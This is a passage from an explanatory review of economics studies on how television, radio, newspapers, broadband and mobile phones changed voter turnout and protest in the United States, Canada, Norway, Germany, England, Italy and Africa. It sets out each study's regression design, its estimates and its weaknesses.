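$Y_{it}$ is the percentage of eligible people in county $i$ who voted for Congress in year $t$, in both presidential years and off-years. $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_{rt}$ are the county and region-by-year effects, and $T_{it}$ is the number of years since the county's first station opened. For stations that opened before 1946, the count starts in 1946 because hardly anyone owned a set earlier. $\text{Off}_t$ equals 1 in off-years and $\text{Pres}_t$ equals 1 in presidential years, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the effects of one year of television in each kind of election. $X_{it}$ contains the gap between the Republican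 and Democratic votes and seven county characteristics, such as income and schooling. The sum allows the trend in turnout to vary with $Z_i$, which contains population, income and turnout in 1940.

The table gives the change in turnout, in percentage points, for each year of television:

| Elections | County and region-by-year effects only | With all controls | Standard error, with all controls |
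|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.416 | −0.136 | 0.041 |
| Off-year | −0.489 | −0.196 | 0.048 |
| Presidential | −0.332 | −0.067 | 0.044 |

Ten years of television lowered off-year turnout by about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.9). In presidential years the estimated drop was 0.7 points per decade, but the interval runs from a 1.5-point drop to a 0.2-point gain, so television may have had no effect on turnout in those elections.

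The controls shrink the overall estimate by two thirds, so most of the raw association came from differences between counties that got television early and those that got it later. If measured differences matter this much, unmeasured ones might too. In response, Gentzkow also let turnout trends vary with a county's urban share, population density or non-White share, and the off-year estimate stayed between −0.187 and −0.193.

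He also divided the counties into thirds by each of six characteristics and ran a simpler regression within each third. All 18 estimates were negative, and 17 were statistically significant. Most were larger in magnitude than the main estimate because the simpler regression omits most of the controls. Television's effect was −0.447 points a year in the least densely populated third and −0.289 in the most densely populated, so a change in city life is unlikely to explain the result.

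The effect also varied between counties in ways consistent with a causal effect. It was more than twice as large in counties whose income, schooling and other characteristics predicted television ownership one standard deviation above average. It was about 60% larger where turnout responded unusually strongly to close races, presumably because more people there were undecided about whether to vote. In off-years, it was 18% larger for every six or so additional congressional districts in a television market, but in presidential years it did not vary with the number of districts. This difference supports the idea that television lowered turnout by displacing local information, although the 1952 survey did not show a matching difference in what people knew.

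### The total by 1970

To estimate television's total effect, Gentzkow calculated how much higher turnout outside the South would have been in 1970 if television had never arrived. He did this with three models:

| Assumption about television's effect | Off-year elections | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|
| The same every year and in every county | −4.1 | −1.3 |
| Differs between counties | −9.5 | −6.2 |
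| Differs between counties and can weaken over time (preferred) | −5.6 | −3.1 |

Outside the South, average turnout in the 1980s and 1990s was lower than in the 1950s by 11 points in off-year elections and 13 points in presidential elections. By his preferred estimates, television accounts for about half of the off-year decline and a quarter of the presidential decline. Across the three models, the estimates range from 37% to 86% of the off-year decline and from 10% to 48% of the presidential decline.

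The first model probably understates the total because the effect was largest in the most populous counties. The second probably overstates it because it applies the early yearly loss to every later year. The third adds the square of $T_{it}$ to the regression so that the yearly loss can shrink, but the data hardly determine how fast. In one version the total effect after $t$ years is $-0.160t + 0.0255t^2$, which returns to zero after about six years. In another, the return to zero takes most of a century.

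After 1952, turnout moved roughly in parallel in counties that got television early and counties that got it late. That could mean that television had the same steady effect everywhere, or that its effect was fading in the early counties and had been weaker from the start in the late ones. A comparison between counties cannot show which explanation is right. Gentzkow advises interpreting the magnitudes "with a great deal of caution". The finding that television reduced off-year turnout is much firmer than any estimate of how much of the national decline it caused.

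Some of the loss probably affected people who never bought a television. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson used the uneven arrival of television to study American newspapers from 1944 to 1964. They found that television took readers and advertising from newspapers, especially evening papers. Newspapers then printed less news, and especially less original reporting.

### Public and private television in Canada

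American television brought a lot of entertainment, a little national news and almost no local politics. Because these arrived together, the American data cannot show whether people stopped voting because they had a television or because of what was on it. In Canada, two kinds of television station offered different news on the same device.

Canadian television began in Montreal and Toronto in September 1952. The government wanted to cover a vast country quickly, before viewers came to depend on American programmes, so until 1958 it allowed only one station in each area. That station belonged either to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), the public broadcaster, or to a private company. By 1958, Canada had 12 public and 43 private transmitters, about 90% of Canadians could receive television, and the average household watched for four and three-quarter hours a day.

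Public and private stations both carried the CBC's national programmes, and private stations added local news (Brock University, *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement*, 2026). They had a commercial reason to do so, since local news was cheap to make and helped to pay for imported American shows. Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, used programme records to measure the difference. In prime time, private stations broadcast 40 minutes of locally produced news and information for every hour produced nationally, while public stations broadcast 18. In the daytime, about 96% of news and information programming on private stations was local, compared with 5% on public ones.

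Bühler and Dickens followed turnout in 263 federal electoral districts over the seven general elections from 1935 to 1958. Like Olken in Indonesia, they predicted the strength of each district's signal with an engineering model. But a district near Toronto would have got television early wherever the hills were, and such districts may differ from remote ones in ways that affect voting. To deal with this, they simulated 500 alternative histories of the network. Each transmitter received a score that was higher the earlier it had really opened, plus a random shock. Before the shock, Toronto scored 1 and the remote northern town of Timmins, which waited until 1957, scored 0.69. For each year, they switched on as many transmitters as had really been active, starting with the highest scores. A district's average signal across the 500 histories is its expected signal, and they added it to the regression:

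$$Y_{dt} = \alpha_d + \delta_t + \beta S_{dt} + \lambda (S_{dt} \times P_{dt}) + \mu E_{dt} + \kappa (E_{dt} \times P_{dt}) + \rho P_{dt} + \varepsilon_{dt}$$

$S_{dt}$ is the actual signal in district $d$ at election $t$, $E_{dt}$ is the expected signal, and $P_{dt}$ equals 1 if the station is private. The formula leaves out controls for the district's initial characteristics. With the expected signal held constant, the regression compares districts that received a stronger or weaker signal than their position would predict. The effect of public television is $\beta$, and the effect of private television is $\beta + \lambda$. In the 2024 paper, $\beta$ was negative and $\lambda$ was positive and about as large, so the estimated effect of private television was close to zero.

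According to 190researchblog's summary, *National Content, Local Consequences*, the version the two economists published in 2026 estimates that turnout fell 2.1 points in districts with public television, relative to districts with none. In districts with private television, turnout was indistinguishable from its earlier level. The earlier paper estimated a fall of 2 to 3 points for television as a whole and noted that 8% to 12% of district races were decided by margins that small. Turnout also fell faster in Canada than in the United States, where the yearly rate Gentzkow estimated for off-year elections implies a fall of only about 1.2 points in six years.

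The evidence is against several other explanations for why turnout fell only where the station was public. Entertainment cannot explain the difference, because private stations carried slightly more of it than public ones. Newspaper circulation in 42 cities fell at similar rates whichever kind of station arrived. Neither kind of station shifted votes between the Liberals and the Conservatives, as might have happened if the CBC's politics had put some voters off. Entertainment and the loss of newspaper readers may still have lowered turnout everywhere, with local news offsetting the drop in districts with private stations.

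A weakness of the Canadian study is that station ownership was not assigned at random. The CBC opened first in the two largest cities, and the government offered private licences only for places that the announced public stations would not serve. The simulations correct for when and where a signal arrived, but not for who owned the transmitter. If voters in big cities reacted more strongly to television for some other reason, the regression would wrongly attribute that difference to the CBC's programmes. Bühler and Dickens reply that turnout in districts with public stations and districts with private ones followed similar trends before television. Their estimate of the difference between the effects of public and private stations was similar in size under three methods of correcting for location, but under one of them it was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

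The published study also found, according to 190researchblog, that members of Parliament from districts with public television talked less about their own districts, by about 0.29 standard deviations, and voted with their party more often than members from districts with private television. The electoral advantage of already holding the seat rose by about 11% in public districts and not at all in private ones. These results have been less stable than the one on turnout. The 2024 paper found no advantage for sitting members under either kind of station, and no change in how members from public districts spoke. It found instead that members from private districts talked more about the places they represented.

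### State television and cable in Norway

In Norway, by contrast, public television caused a modest but statistically significant rise in turnout. The state service, modeled on the BBC, started in 1960 and took more than two decades to cover the country because engineers had to carry the signal over mountains to small, scattered communities. Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, used this slow spread to study turnout by municipality over four decades, along with a survey of the same people at three successive national elections. Television quickly became a major source of political information and raised interest in politics.

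The reason may be that television in Norway replaced radio as a source of political information but did not reduce newspaper subscriptions, as Sørensen explains in BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour*. Local newspapers were the main source on local politics, and their readers now had national television news as well. In Canada, people who got public television bought fewer newspapers. The voting systems may have mattered too. Norwegians vote for party lists, so national news about the parties tells them much of what they need to know, whereas Canadians choose a single member for their district.

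Turnout in Norwegian council elections rose by about as much as in national ones, even though television offered little about local politics. Sørensen finds this surprising and suggests that interest in national politics spilled over into local politics. If it did, a medium can raise turnout in a race without covering it.

Commercial television then lowered turnout in the same country. Norway liberalised broadcasting in 1981, and cable networks reached some places well before others. *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that turnout in municipal elections fell significantly as cable spread. People in places with cable also came across less political information in the media, especially those with less schooling, who watched more cable. The fall in turnout seems to have led councils to spend less overall and give education a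 larger share of the budget.

This comparison holds the country, its voting system and the device constant while the content changes. But the two rollouts were about two decades apart, and cable had more political information to displace because it arrived in homes that already had a public channel with serious news, whereas state television arrived in homes that had radio and newspapers. More channels also make it easier to avoid the news, as Prior argued for the United States.

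Cable does not always lower turnout. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the arrival of Fox News, the American cable news channel, and found more votes for Republicans and evidence of higher turnout. Local news in a language that viewers prefer can have a larger effect. *Media Markets and Localism*, by Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel, found that Hispanic turnout rose by 5 to 10 percentage points relative to non-Hispanic turnout in American markets that gained local Spanish-language television news. This figure overstates the gain in Hispanic turnout if non-Hispanic turnout fell. The stations also arrived where Hispanic communities were growing fast, so more active campaigning for Hispanic votes may explain part of the rise.

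### Radio and newspapers

Radio also brought entertainment into American homes, yet it seems to have raised turnout. The economist David Strömberg found in 2004 that voting in elections for governor increased as more households acquired radios during the New Deal of the 1930s. Gentzkow suggests two reasons why radio's effect differed from television's. The first is that people can listen while they read, so radio took less time away from newspapers. Newspaper circulation per person turned sharply downwards when television arrived but not when radio did. The second is that radio carried more political coverage than television and may have been a larger improvement on what people had before, especially in the countryside.

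Newspapers also raised turnout. Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson estimated in 2011 that each additional daily paper raised turnout by about 0.3 points in both presidential and congressional elections between 1869 and 1928. This is the study that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille later reanalysed. Most of the gain came from the first paper in a place. After radio and television arrived, newspapers had less influence on presidential turnout but about as much as before on congressional turnout, which is consistent with broadcasters taking over national news and leaving local races to the press.

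A single newspaper's effect on turnout is small compared with the 4 to 9 points that Gentzkow attributes to television in off-years. The figures are not directly comparable, because television drew people away from both radio and every newspaper. Still, other causes may explain part of the gap, such as parties changing how they campaigned in places with a station, or people spending more evenings at home.

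Even a newspaper can lower turnout if it displaces one with more local news. The economists Lisa George and Joel Waldfogel found that as the *New York Times* expanded into other American cities, educated readers there turned away from their local papers. An early version of their study found that where the *Times* grew fastest, educated people voted less in off-year elections but not in presidential ones. The *Times* carries far more political news than 1950s television did, but little of it is about local candidates in other cities.

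### What arrives and what it displaces

| What arrived | Political content | What people gave up | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial television, United States | Brief national news, little on local races | Newspapers and radio | Down 4.1 to 9.5 points in off-years by 1970 |
| Public television, Canada | Mostly national news | Newspapers and radio | Down 2.1 points |
| Private television, Canada | National news plus local news | Newspapers and radio | No detectable change |
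| State television, Norway | Serious national news | Radio but not newspapers | Up modestly |
| Commercial cable, Norway | Little | Other sources of political information | Down in municipal elections |
| Radio, United States | More than early television | Few newspapers | Up in elections for governor |
| Daily newspapers, United States | Extensive, including local races | Little | Up about 0.3 points per paper |

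Television appears in the table with rises, falls and no change, so the device alone does not determine the sign. Ownership does not either, since public television lowered turnout in Canada and raised it in Norway. The cases are easier to reconcile if we ask how much a voter learns about a particular race after the new medium arrives. For race $r$, the change in information is roughly

$$\Delta I_r = n_r h - \sum_k p_{kr} d_k$$

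where $h$ is the time spent on the new medium, $n_r$ is how much it conveys about the race per hour, $d_k$ is the time lost by an older source $k$, and $p_{kr}$ is how much that source conveyed per hour. Turnout should rise when $\Delta I_r$ is positive and fall when it is negative. For an American House race in the 1950s, $n_r$ was close to zero and people gave up newspapers that covered the race, so the sum is negative. For the presidency, $n_r$ was larger and the loss smaller. In Norway, $d_k$ was about zero for newspapers, so state television was almost pure gain. In Canada's private districts, local television news roughly replaced what people no longer read.

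The formula fits these cases partly because it was based on them. No study in the table measured every term, and the Norwegian council elections fit poorly unless interest in one race carries over to another. The formula also covers only information, leaving out other influences such as persuasion, party organisation and the appeal of free evening entertainment. For a new medium such as a chatbot, a forecaster would have to estimate $n_r$, $h$ and $d_k$ while people's habits were still changing, whereas economists studying television had decades of records.

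## Broadband and voter turnout

Broadband lowered turnout by three to five percentage points in the small West German municipalities that Falck and colleagues studied, but it appears to have raised turnout in Norway and in the Italian province of Trento. In Italy as a whole, broadband lowered turnout at first, but the effect had largely disappeared by 2013. Television's effect also differed between countries, and differences in programmes explained much of that variation. Broadband has no programme schedule, so the political information it brings depends on what users look for and on what the press and the parties have put online.

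### How broadband could change turnout

Ellingsen, Hernæs and Skorge (2024), in *Does High-speed Internet Erode Voter Turnout?*, set out the rival explanations in a form close to this:

| What broadband changes | Why that might matter for voting | Expected effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Online entertainment replaces news | People know less about the candidates | Lower |
| Online news adds to existing sources | People know more about the candidates | Higher |
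| Parties and protest movements can reach people more cheaply | More people hear from someone who wants their vote | Higher |
| Skilled workers' wages rise faster than other people's | Poorer people feel that they have less influence | Lower |
| Unemployment falls | People have less free time but are also less alienated | Either |

The first explanation is the one Gentzkow gave for television, and Prior applied it early to the internet in *Efficient Choice, Inefficient Democracy?* (2001). Broadband may also have weakened the groups that bring people into public life. *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2018) found that faster access reduced participation in some voluntary organisations.

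Newspapers and broadcasters also went online, which supports the second explanation. Someone who cancels a newspaper subscription may be reading the same paper on a screen, so a fall in print circulation does not prove that people see less news. Ellingsen and colleagues object that earlier studies that found lower turnout did not check whether total exposure to news had dropped.

Several of these mechanisms can work at once, so the theory is compatible with turnout rising, falling or staying the same. To find out which mechanisms were at work, researchers have to look at the steps between broadband and turnout, such as whether newspapers lost readers, which parties gained and whether incomes changed.

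### Television viewers in Germany

In a second comparison, Falck and colleagues looked at 1,800 West German municipalities that were all beyond the 4,200-metre limit. The company could connect some of them fairly cheaply to another exchange nearby, but others had no such exchange. Coverage was about 14 points lower in the municipalities without one. The four estimates of the effect of full coverage on turnout ranged from −2.8 to −3.7 points, similar to the main result, though only one was significant at the 5% level. In a placebo test, neither being beyond the limit nor lacking a closer exchange predicted changes in turnout during the 1990s, before anyone had broadband.

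In the main sample, broadband coverage rose by 77 percentage points and turnout fell by 7.5. If full coverage lowers turnout by 3.6 points, broadband would account for about 2.8 points of the fall, or more than a third. This assumes that broadband had no effect on places without it.

After reunification, the state telephone company installed a fibre system called OPAL in 213 East German exchange areas, home to about 11% of the East German population. OPAL was the most modern equipment available, but it turned out to be incompatible with DSL, and broadband coverage in these areas was 8 or 9 percentage points lower than elsewhere in the same county. Falck and colleagues found no effect on turnout there. They suggest this is because East Germans, who had lived in a democracy for less than ten years in the period before broadband, had less settled voting and media habits. But the estimates range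 from −0.9 to +1.7 points with standard errors of about 4 points, so the data are also compatible with the West German effect.

Broadband reduced turnout in West Germany mainly in federal and state elections. The effect in local elections was much smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Broadband reduced television viewing, the main source of news on non-local politics, but not newspaper circulation. People also spent more time on entertainment. These findings fit the replacement account, but they come from a period when the web consisted mostly of linked pages and German campaigns made little use of social media.

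Czernich (2011), in *Broadband Internet and Political Participation*, used the same telephone network and found the opposite. She estimated that turnout in the 2005 federal election rose by 1.17 percentage points in a municipality where 78% of households gained access to DSL. Her instrument was the distance from a municipality to its nearest exchange. Falck and colleagues object that distance below 4,200 metres affects the speed of a connection but hardly affects whether a household can have one. Distance may also be related to other things that influence voting, especially in the East, where the company chose its sites only in the 1990s. Falck and colleagues' method is more convincing because it compares municipalities on the same exchange that lie on either side of the distance at which DSL stopped working. The sign of the estimated effect can therefore depend on a seemingly small choice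 of method.

### Rain in England

The largest estimated fall comes from English local elections. The share of British households with broadband rose from 6% in 2003 to 74% in 2011. Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019), in *Internet and Politics*, matched subscriptions to turnout in 7,707 wards, the small districts that elect councillors, between 2006 and 2010. Their regression was

$$\ln Y_{it} = \delta_l + \eta_t + \beta N_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

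where $Y_{it}$ is turnout among registered voters in ward $i$ and year $t$, $N_{it}$ is the share of households that subscribe to broadband, and $X_{it}$ contains characteristics of the ward and the election. The constants $\delta_l$ and $\eta_t$ are for the local authority and the year. More than 40% of the wards held only one election in the period, so the regression has no separate constant for each ward. It compares different wards in the same local authority, whereas the German study compares each municipality with its own past.

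Because wards with more subscribers are also richer and better educated, Gavazza and colleagues used the previous year's rainfall as an instrument for broadband subscription. Water gets into underground cables and joints, and unreliable service makes households less likely to subscribe. The regulator Ofcom estimated that a very wet month brings about 50,000 more faults than a dry one, an increase of 15%. Each extra millimetre of average daily rain lowered a ward's share of subscribers by about 1.7 percentage points, and the instrument had an F-statistic of 56.

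The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.12 without the instrument and −0.69 with it (standard error 0.26). Taken literally, the second estimate means that going from no subscribers to universal subscription would halve turnout. Gavazza and colleagues start from average turnout of 43%, spread that loss evenly, and report that turnout falls by 0.21 percentage points for each extra percentage point of broadband subscription. For a small change near the average, the coefficient implies a fall of about 0.3 points for each extra point.

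Rain is a strong instrument for broadband, but its validity is questionable because it must affect turnout only through broadband. Gavazza and colleagues rule out the obvious alternatives by controlling for rain on polling day and in the month before. They also control for elevation, the ruggedness of the land and house prices. But wet and dry wards within one local authority may still differ in who lives there and how they make their living, and a year of flooding could itself make people care more about the council.

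To check for this, Gavazza and colleagues matched each ward's turnout in elections held between 1996 and 2000, before broadband had spread, with its rainfall and subscriptions nine years later. Future broadband cannot have affected past voting, so the estimate should be zero. It was −0.48, with a standard error of 0.45. They take this as support for their method because it is not statistically different from zero. But it is also about 70% as large as the main estimate and not statistically different from that either. Some of the measured effect may therefore reflect differences between wet and dry wards that existed before broadband.

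Two other results make a fall in turnout more believable. Without the instrument, the placebo estimate was only −0.04, a third of the later figure. The estimates were also similar when Gavazza and colleagues replaced rain with other instruments, including the length of the wire from the exchange to the house. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A four-standard-deviation change in rainfall within a local authority changes broadband subscriptions by only 2.2 points, so the data contain almost no information about the effect of a 50- or 100-point change.

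The fall was largest in wards with many young people and few graduates:

| Wards with | Estimate of $\beta$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest graduates | −1.26 | 0.48 |
| Most graduates | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Youngest residents | −1.05 | 0.54 |
| Oldest residents | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Lowest socio-economic status | −0.95 | 0.57 |
| Highest socio-economic status | −0.49 | 0.29 |

All three contrasts point the same way, but their margins of error overlap and they compare wards, not people. Survey evidence supports the pattern, since younger and less educated people were less likely to use the internet for news. As broadband spread, local newspapers also lost more readers than the German study had found. Where broadband was more common, local taxes and council spending seem to have been lower, especially spending on housing and social services, which matter most to the groups whose turnout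 fell most. Gavazza and colleagues consider this result less conclusive than the one on turnout.

### Leaving and returning in Italy

In Italy, the people who stopped voting after broadband arrived seem to have been well informed. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2013) compared municipalities by their distance from the nearest major telephone exchange, which largely determined the cost of bringing broadband there. Places near an exchange may always have voted differently from remote ones, so the researchers measured how the gap between them changed once broadband arrived, assuming that nothing else altered it at the same time.

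Going from no broadband access to full access lowered turnout by about 7 percentage points between the parliamentary elections of 1996–2001 and those of 2006–2008. The parties that lost the most votes were ideologically extreme and outside the main coalitions, and their supporters tend to follow politics closely. This is hard to reconcile with the replacement account, which predicts that the people least interested in politics will drop out first. But the evidence is indirect, because Campante and colleagues infer who stayed at home from the votes that parties lost in each municipality.

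They explain the result with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. A dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Broadband first made it easier to leave, because people who were tired of the established parties could argue about politics online without voting for any of them. But those people were still interested in politics, and abstaining did not let them escape the government's decisions, so they were an attractive target for anyone who wanted to found a new party. The internet also made founding one cheap.

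The Five Star Movement, a protest party that organised largely online, had local groups that used the website Meetup.com. These groups formed earlier and grew faster where broadband was available. In local elections from 2008 onwards, the movement was also more likely to be on the ballot in those places and won more votes there. Turnout in the national referendums of 2009 and 2011, which had an anti-establishment character, was higher in better-connected municipalities too. By the 2013 parliamentary election, the first national election the movement contested, most of broadband's negative effect on turnout had gone.

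The reversal happened once, in one country, during a financial crisis that had discredited the older parties. Campante and colleagues show that the movement did better where broadband was available, but not that a similar party would have appeared in a calmer period. Their comparison between places also misses any effect the movement had on national turnout, including any voters it brought back in towns without broadband once it was campaigning everywhere.

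*Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era* (Poy and Schüller, 2016) linked faster broadband to higher turnout at the same 2013 election in Trento, a mountainous province in northern Italy, but did not find that the Five Star Movement contributed to the rise. The provincial government paid for the broadband in rural areas that private companies had not served, and it was installed in stages between 2011 and 2014. Across 159 municipalities, the change in turnout between 2008 and 2013 was about 3.3 points higher in those that had had the service for at least 18 months than in those still waiting for it. A simpler comparison between places with and without the service found no significant effect. Between 2006 and 2008, before the programme began, turnout was unrelated to the order in which municipalities later got the service.

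The 3.3-point gain in turnout is estimated from few municipalities. Going by the shares that Poy and Schüller report, about 17 had had the service for 18 months and about 15 did not have it yet. The whole area had only nine subscriptions to the faster connection in early 2014. Ordinary broadband subscriptions rose instead, perhaps because residents learned from the building work that broadband was available. Subscriptions were almost 21 points higher in the municipalities that had been connected longest, and dividing the gain in turnout by this difference gives an effect of 15.4 points among people who subscribed.

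That last number is hard to believe. About 79% of voters turned out in these municipalities in 2013. If subscribers would otherwise have voted at that rate, broadband would have had to get nearly three-quarters of the subscribers who would have abstained to vote. More likely, the 3.3 points are too high, or some people voted because of what their connected neighbours told them. The published version, *Internet and voting in the social media era* (2020), adds evidence that social media use was a major reason for the rise. The Five Star Movement gained nothing consistent from the programme, so voters in Trento do not seem to have returned in the way that Campante and colleagues describe.

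Opposition parties also gained from the internet in Malaysia, a semi-authoritarian state where one coalition had long held power. The economist Luke Miner used each electoral district's distance from the main providers' trunk lines to predict how many people there were online, and found that the governing coalition lost votes where the internet spread. Campante and colleagues and Gavazza and colleagues say he found that turnout rose, while Poy and Schüller, citing a later version than Campante and colleagues did, say he found no effect on turnout. Because these accounts conflict, only his finding on party support is safe to use.

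### Norway's broadband reform

Norway's parliament decided in 1998 that every household should be able to get broadband at a reasonable price, and almost all could by 2008. The state subsidised the network. Mountains, scattered settlement and existing infrastructure largely determined which places got it first. Ellingsen and colleagues followed 399 municipalities through the local elections of 1995, 1999, 2003 and 2007, using fixed effects for each municipality and for each county in each election year.

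Full coverage raised turnout by 1.3 points compared with no coverage. Ellingsen and colleagues express the same result as a gain of 0.96 points for a rise of 72 points in coverage, which is two standard deviations. They then used coverage as an instrument for subscriptions and found a gain of 3.77 points for a rise of 41 points in the share of households that subscribed. The second figure is much larger because each extra point of coverage led to only about 0.15 points of extra subscriptions:

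$$\frac{0.0134}{0.1465} \approx 0.091 \text{ points of turnout per point of subscriptions}$$

As with television, the division assumes that the new medium did not affect non-users.

The rise was smaller in national elections. Coverage in a later year did not predict turnout in an earlier one, which supports the parallel trends assumption. Ellingsen and colleagues also applied one of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's methods to the 2003 election, using the 210 municipalities that still had no coverage as an untreated comparison group. Turnout rose by 1.69 points more in the 189 municipalities with some coverage.

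The result depends on the controls, however. With only municipality and election fixed effects, the estimated effect of full coverage was 0.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Ellingsen and colleagues let turnout trends vary with a municipality's size, urbanisation and age structure, it was 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Estimates were larger when they compared municipalities within the same county or region. Most of the versions in their appendix, which used other kinds of local trend, showed a clear rise. Turnout most likely rose somewhat, but the effect may be close to zero.

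There is even less evidence on the mechanism. In surveys, Norwegians' average time online rose from 19 minutes a day in 2000 to 60 in 2007, while television viewing held steady and newspaper reading and radio listening declined only slowly. These surveys did not record where people lived, so they cannot show whether media habits changed more in places that got broadband earlier. A second set of surveys did record this, and in them broadband had no detectable effect on how much the average person saw of local politics. It did increase how much people under 44 saw online, and they did not see less in newspapers or on television than older people did. Other research on the same reform found that local newspapers kept their readers and moved towards more serious news.

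Cheaper campaigning probably explains little of the rise in Norwegian turnout. Most parties had run websites since the mid-1990s, the state paid much of the parties' costs, and privacy law limited how precisely they could target voters. If broadband had made campaigning cheaper, small parties should have gained the most, but Ellingsen and colleagues found no clear relation between a party's gains and its size.

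### Jobs and incomes

Broadband changed the Norwegian labour market in ways that television never did, making skilled workers more productive and helping firms fill vacancies. Ellingsen and colleagues confirmed that income inequality rose with coverage. They then asked how much of the effect on turnout passed through inequality, using a method that works in two steps. They first regressed turnout on coverage, inequality and the controls, which gives a coefficient $\eta$ for inequality. Then they removed inequality's estimated contribution,

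$$\tilde{T}_{mt} = T_{mt} - \hat{\eta}\, G_{mt}$$

where $T_{mt}$ is turnout in municipality $m$ and year $t$ and $G_{mt}$ is the local Gini coefficient of income, and regressed the remainder on coverage. If inequality had carried most of the effect, coverage would now have had a much different coefficient. It hardly changed, and the same was true when they used unemployment in place of inequality.

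The method relies on the strong assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both inequality and turnout, but the German and Italian evidence is consistent with its result. West German municipalities on either side of the 4,200-metre limit had similar changes in wages and unemployment, and incomes in Trento did not rise with the length of exposure to faster broadband. On this evidence, the labour market was not an important link between broadband and turnout in the first decade.

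That may be weak evidence about other countries or longer periods. Norway has unusually equal wages, and Ellingsen and colleagues expect broadband to raise inequality more elsewhere. Their data end soon after the rollout, and people may take years to react to a slow loss of relative income.

### Why the estimates disagree

The studies measured different things, so their headline numbers are not directly comparable:

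| Place and elections | Change in broadband | Change in turnout, in points |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 2004–2008 | From no access to full access | −3.2 to −4.8 |
| East Germany, 2004–2008 | From no access to full access | −0.9 to +1.7, none significant |
| Germany, federal election of 2005 (Czernich) | Access for 78% of households | +1.2 |
| England, local elections, 2006–2010 | One more point of subscriptions | −0.21 |
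| Italy, parliamentary elections, 2006–2008 | From no access to full access | −7 |
| Italy, parliamentary election of 2013 | From no access to full access | +1.9, not significant |
| Trento, parliamentary election of 2013 | At least 18 months of faster service | +3.3 |
| Norway, local elections, 2003–2007 | From no access to full access | +1.3 |
| Norway, local elections, 2003–2007 | One more point of subscriptions | +0.09 |

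The difference between access and use explains some of the variation in the size of the estimates. If an extra point of access in England had produced 0.15 points of subscriptions, as in Norway, the English estimate would imply that full access lowers turnout by about 3 points, close to the German figure. If half of the households with access had subscribed, the fall would be about 10 points. The difference between access and use does not explain why some estimates are positive and others negative, because dividing by a take-up rate cannot change an estimate's sign.

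The type of election doesn't explain the differences between countries on its own either. Broadband lowered turnout in national and state elections in West Germany but in local elections in England, while in Norway it raised turnout, most in local elections. These results make more sense given what people gave up for broadband. West Germans watched less television, which covered national politics, and people in England bought fewer local newspapers, which covered local councils. Norwegians gave up little, and their local press improved.

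The Italian results fit well with the idea that broadband's effect on turnout depends on how long ago it arrived. Parties needed several years to learn how to use the internet, and the two Italian studies that cover 2013 both found that the early loss in turnout had disappeared or become a gain. But turnout in Norway rose within a few years of the first connections, before social media were widespread, whereas turnout in England was still falling in 2010. If the effect went from negative to positive as people and parties adapted, turnout in Norway should have fallen first.

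Weak designs may explain part of the disagreement. The West German study has the cleanest source of variation and passes its placebo tests, so its finding that turnout fell three or four points in small towns in the mid-2000s is the firmest result. The size of the effect in England is doubtful because of the rain instrument, in Trento because the estimate depends on so few municipalities, and in Norway because the estimate shrinks almost to nothing under some controls. Discounting the weaker studies makes the positive estimates less certain, but the contrast between West Germany in 2008 and Italy in 2013 remains.

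Existing news media are the most promising explanation for the remaining differences. Ellingsen and colleagues regard Norway, with its influential public broadcaster and strong local press, as close to the best case for online news adding to older sources, and they expect that turnout could fall in countries without such media. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing places with strong and weak local news within one broadband rollout, as Bühler and Dickens did with public and private television in Canada. The explanation fits the results, but they come from only a handful of countries that also differ in voting systems, parties and years of study, so it could easily be wrong about any one country.

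## Mobile internet, social media and protest

People cannot use television or newspapers to contact one another. Mobile phones and social networks let them do so, which makes it much easier to organise. Italy's Five Star Movement built its local groups this way. Most research on the subject has looked at street protest, where the main difficulty is getting strangers to act together.

### From a grievance to a crowd

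A protest needs people who are unhappy about something, who expect enough others to come, and who know where and when to meet. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are angry about a rigged election, and each will march only if at least 200 others do, because a large crowd is safer and harder to ignore. If they cannot tell how angry their neighbours are, all 1,000 may stay at home. A television report on the fraud might raise the number of angry people to 2,000 and still produce no march. A web page where 300 people have promised to march could bring them all out.

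Economists usually separate an information effect, which increases the number of discontented people, from a coordination effect, which makes discontented people more likely to protest. Coordination covers both what people expect others to do and the practical arrangements. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) point out in *Social Media and Protest Participation* that any free newspaper or broadcaster could supply the information. Coordination depends much more on users being able to exchange messages.

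Easier communication could also reduce protest. Governments can use these networks to watch their opponents and spread propaganda. The writer Malcolm Gladwell argued in 2010 that online activism relies on ties too weak to sustain risky action and may replace such action. Knowing that others will protest can also keep people at home if they decide that the crowd can manage without them. An experiment during protests in Hong Kong found signs of this.

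### Lightning and mobile phones in Africa

Mobile coverage reached 9% of Africans in 1998 and 64% in 2012. Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, divided the continent into 10,409 cells of about 55 by 55 kilometres and compared protests in cells of the same country as coverage spread. Their regression, leaving out the control variables, is

$$\ln P_{jct} = \beta_1 \text{Cov}_{jct} + \beta_2 (\Delta \text{GDP}_{ct} \times \text{Cov}_{jct}) + f_j + f_{ct} + u_{jct}$$

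where $P_{jct}$ is the number of protests per 100,000 people (plus one) in cell $j$ of country $c$ in year $t$, $\text{Cov}_{jct}$ is the share of people with a signal, and $\Delta \text{GDP}_{ct}$ is national economic growth. The constants $f_j$ and $f_{ct}$ are for each cell and for each country in each year, and $u_{jct}$ is the error. A recession raises protest across a whole country, and $f_{ct}$ removes that common rise. What remains is $\beta_2$, which measures whether covered places react more strongly to a recession than uncovered ones.

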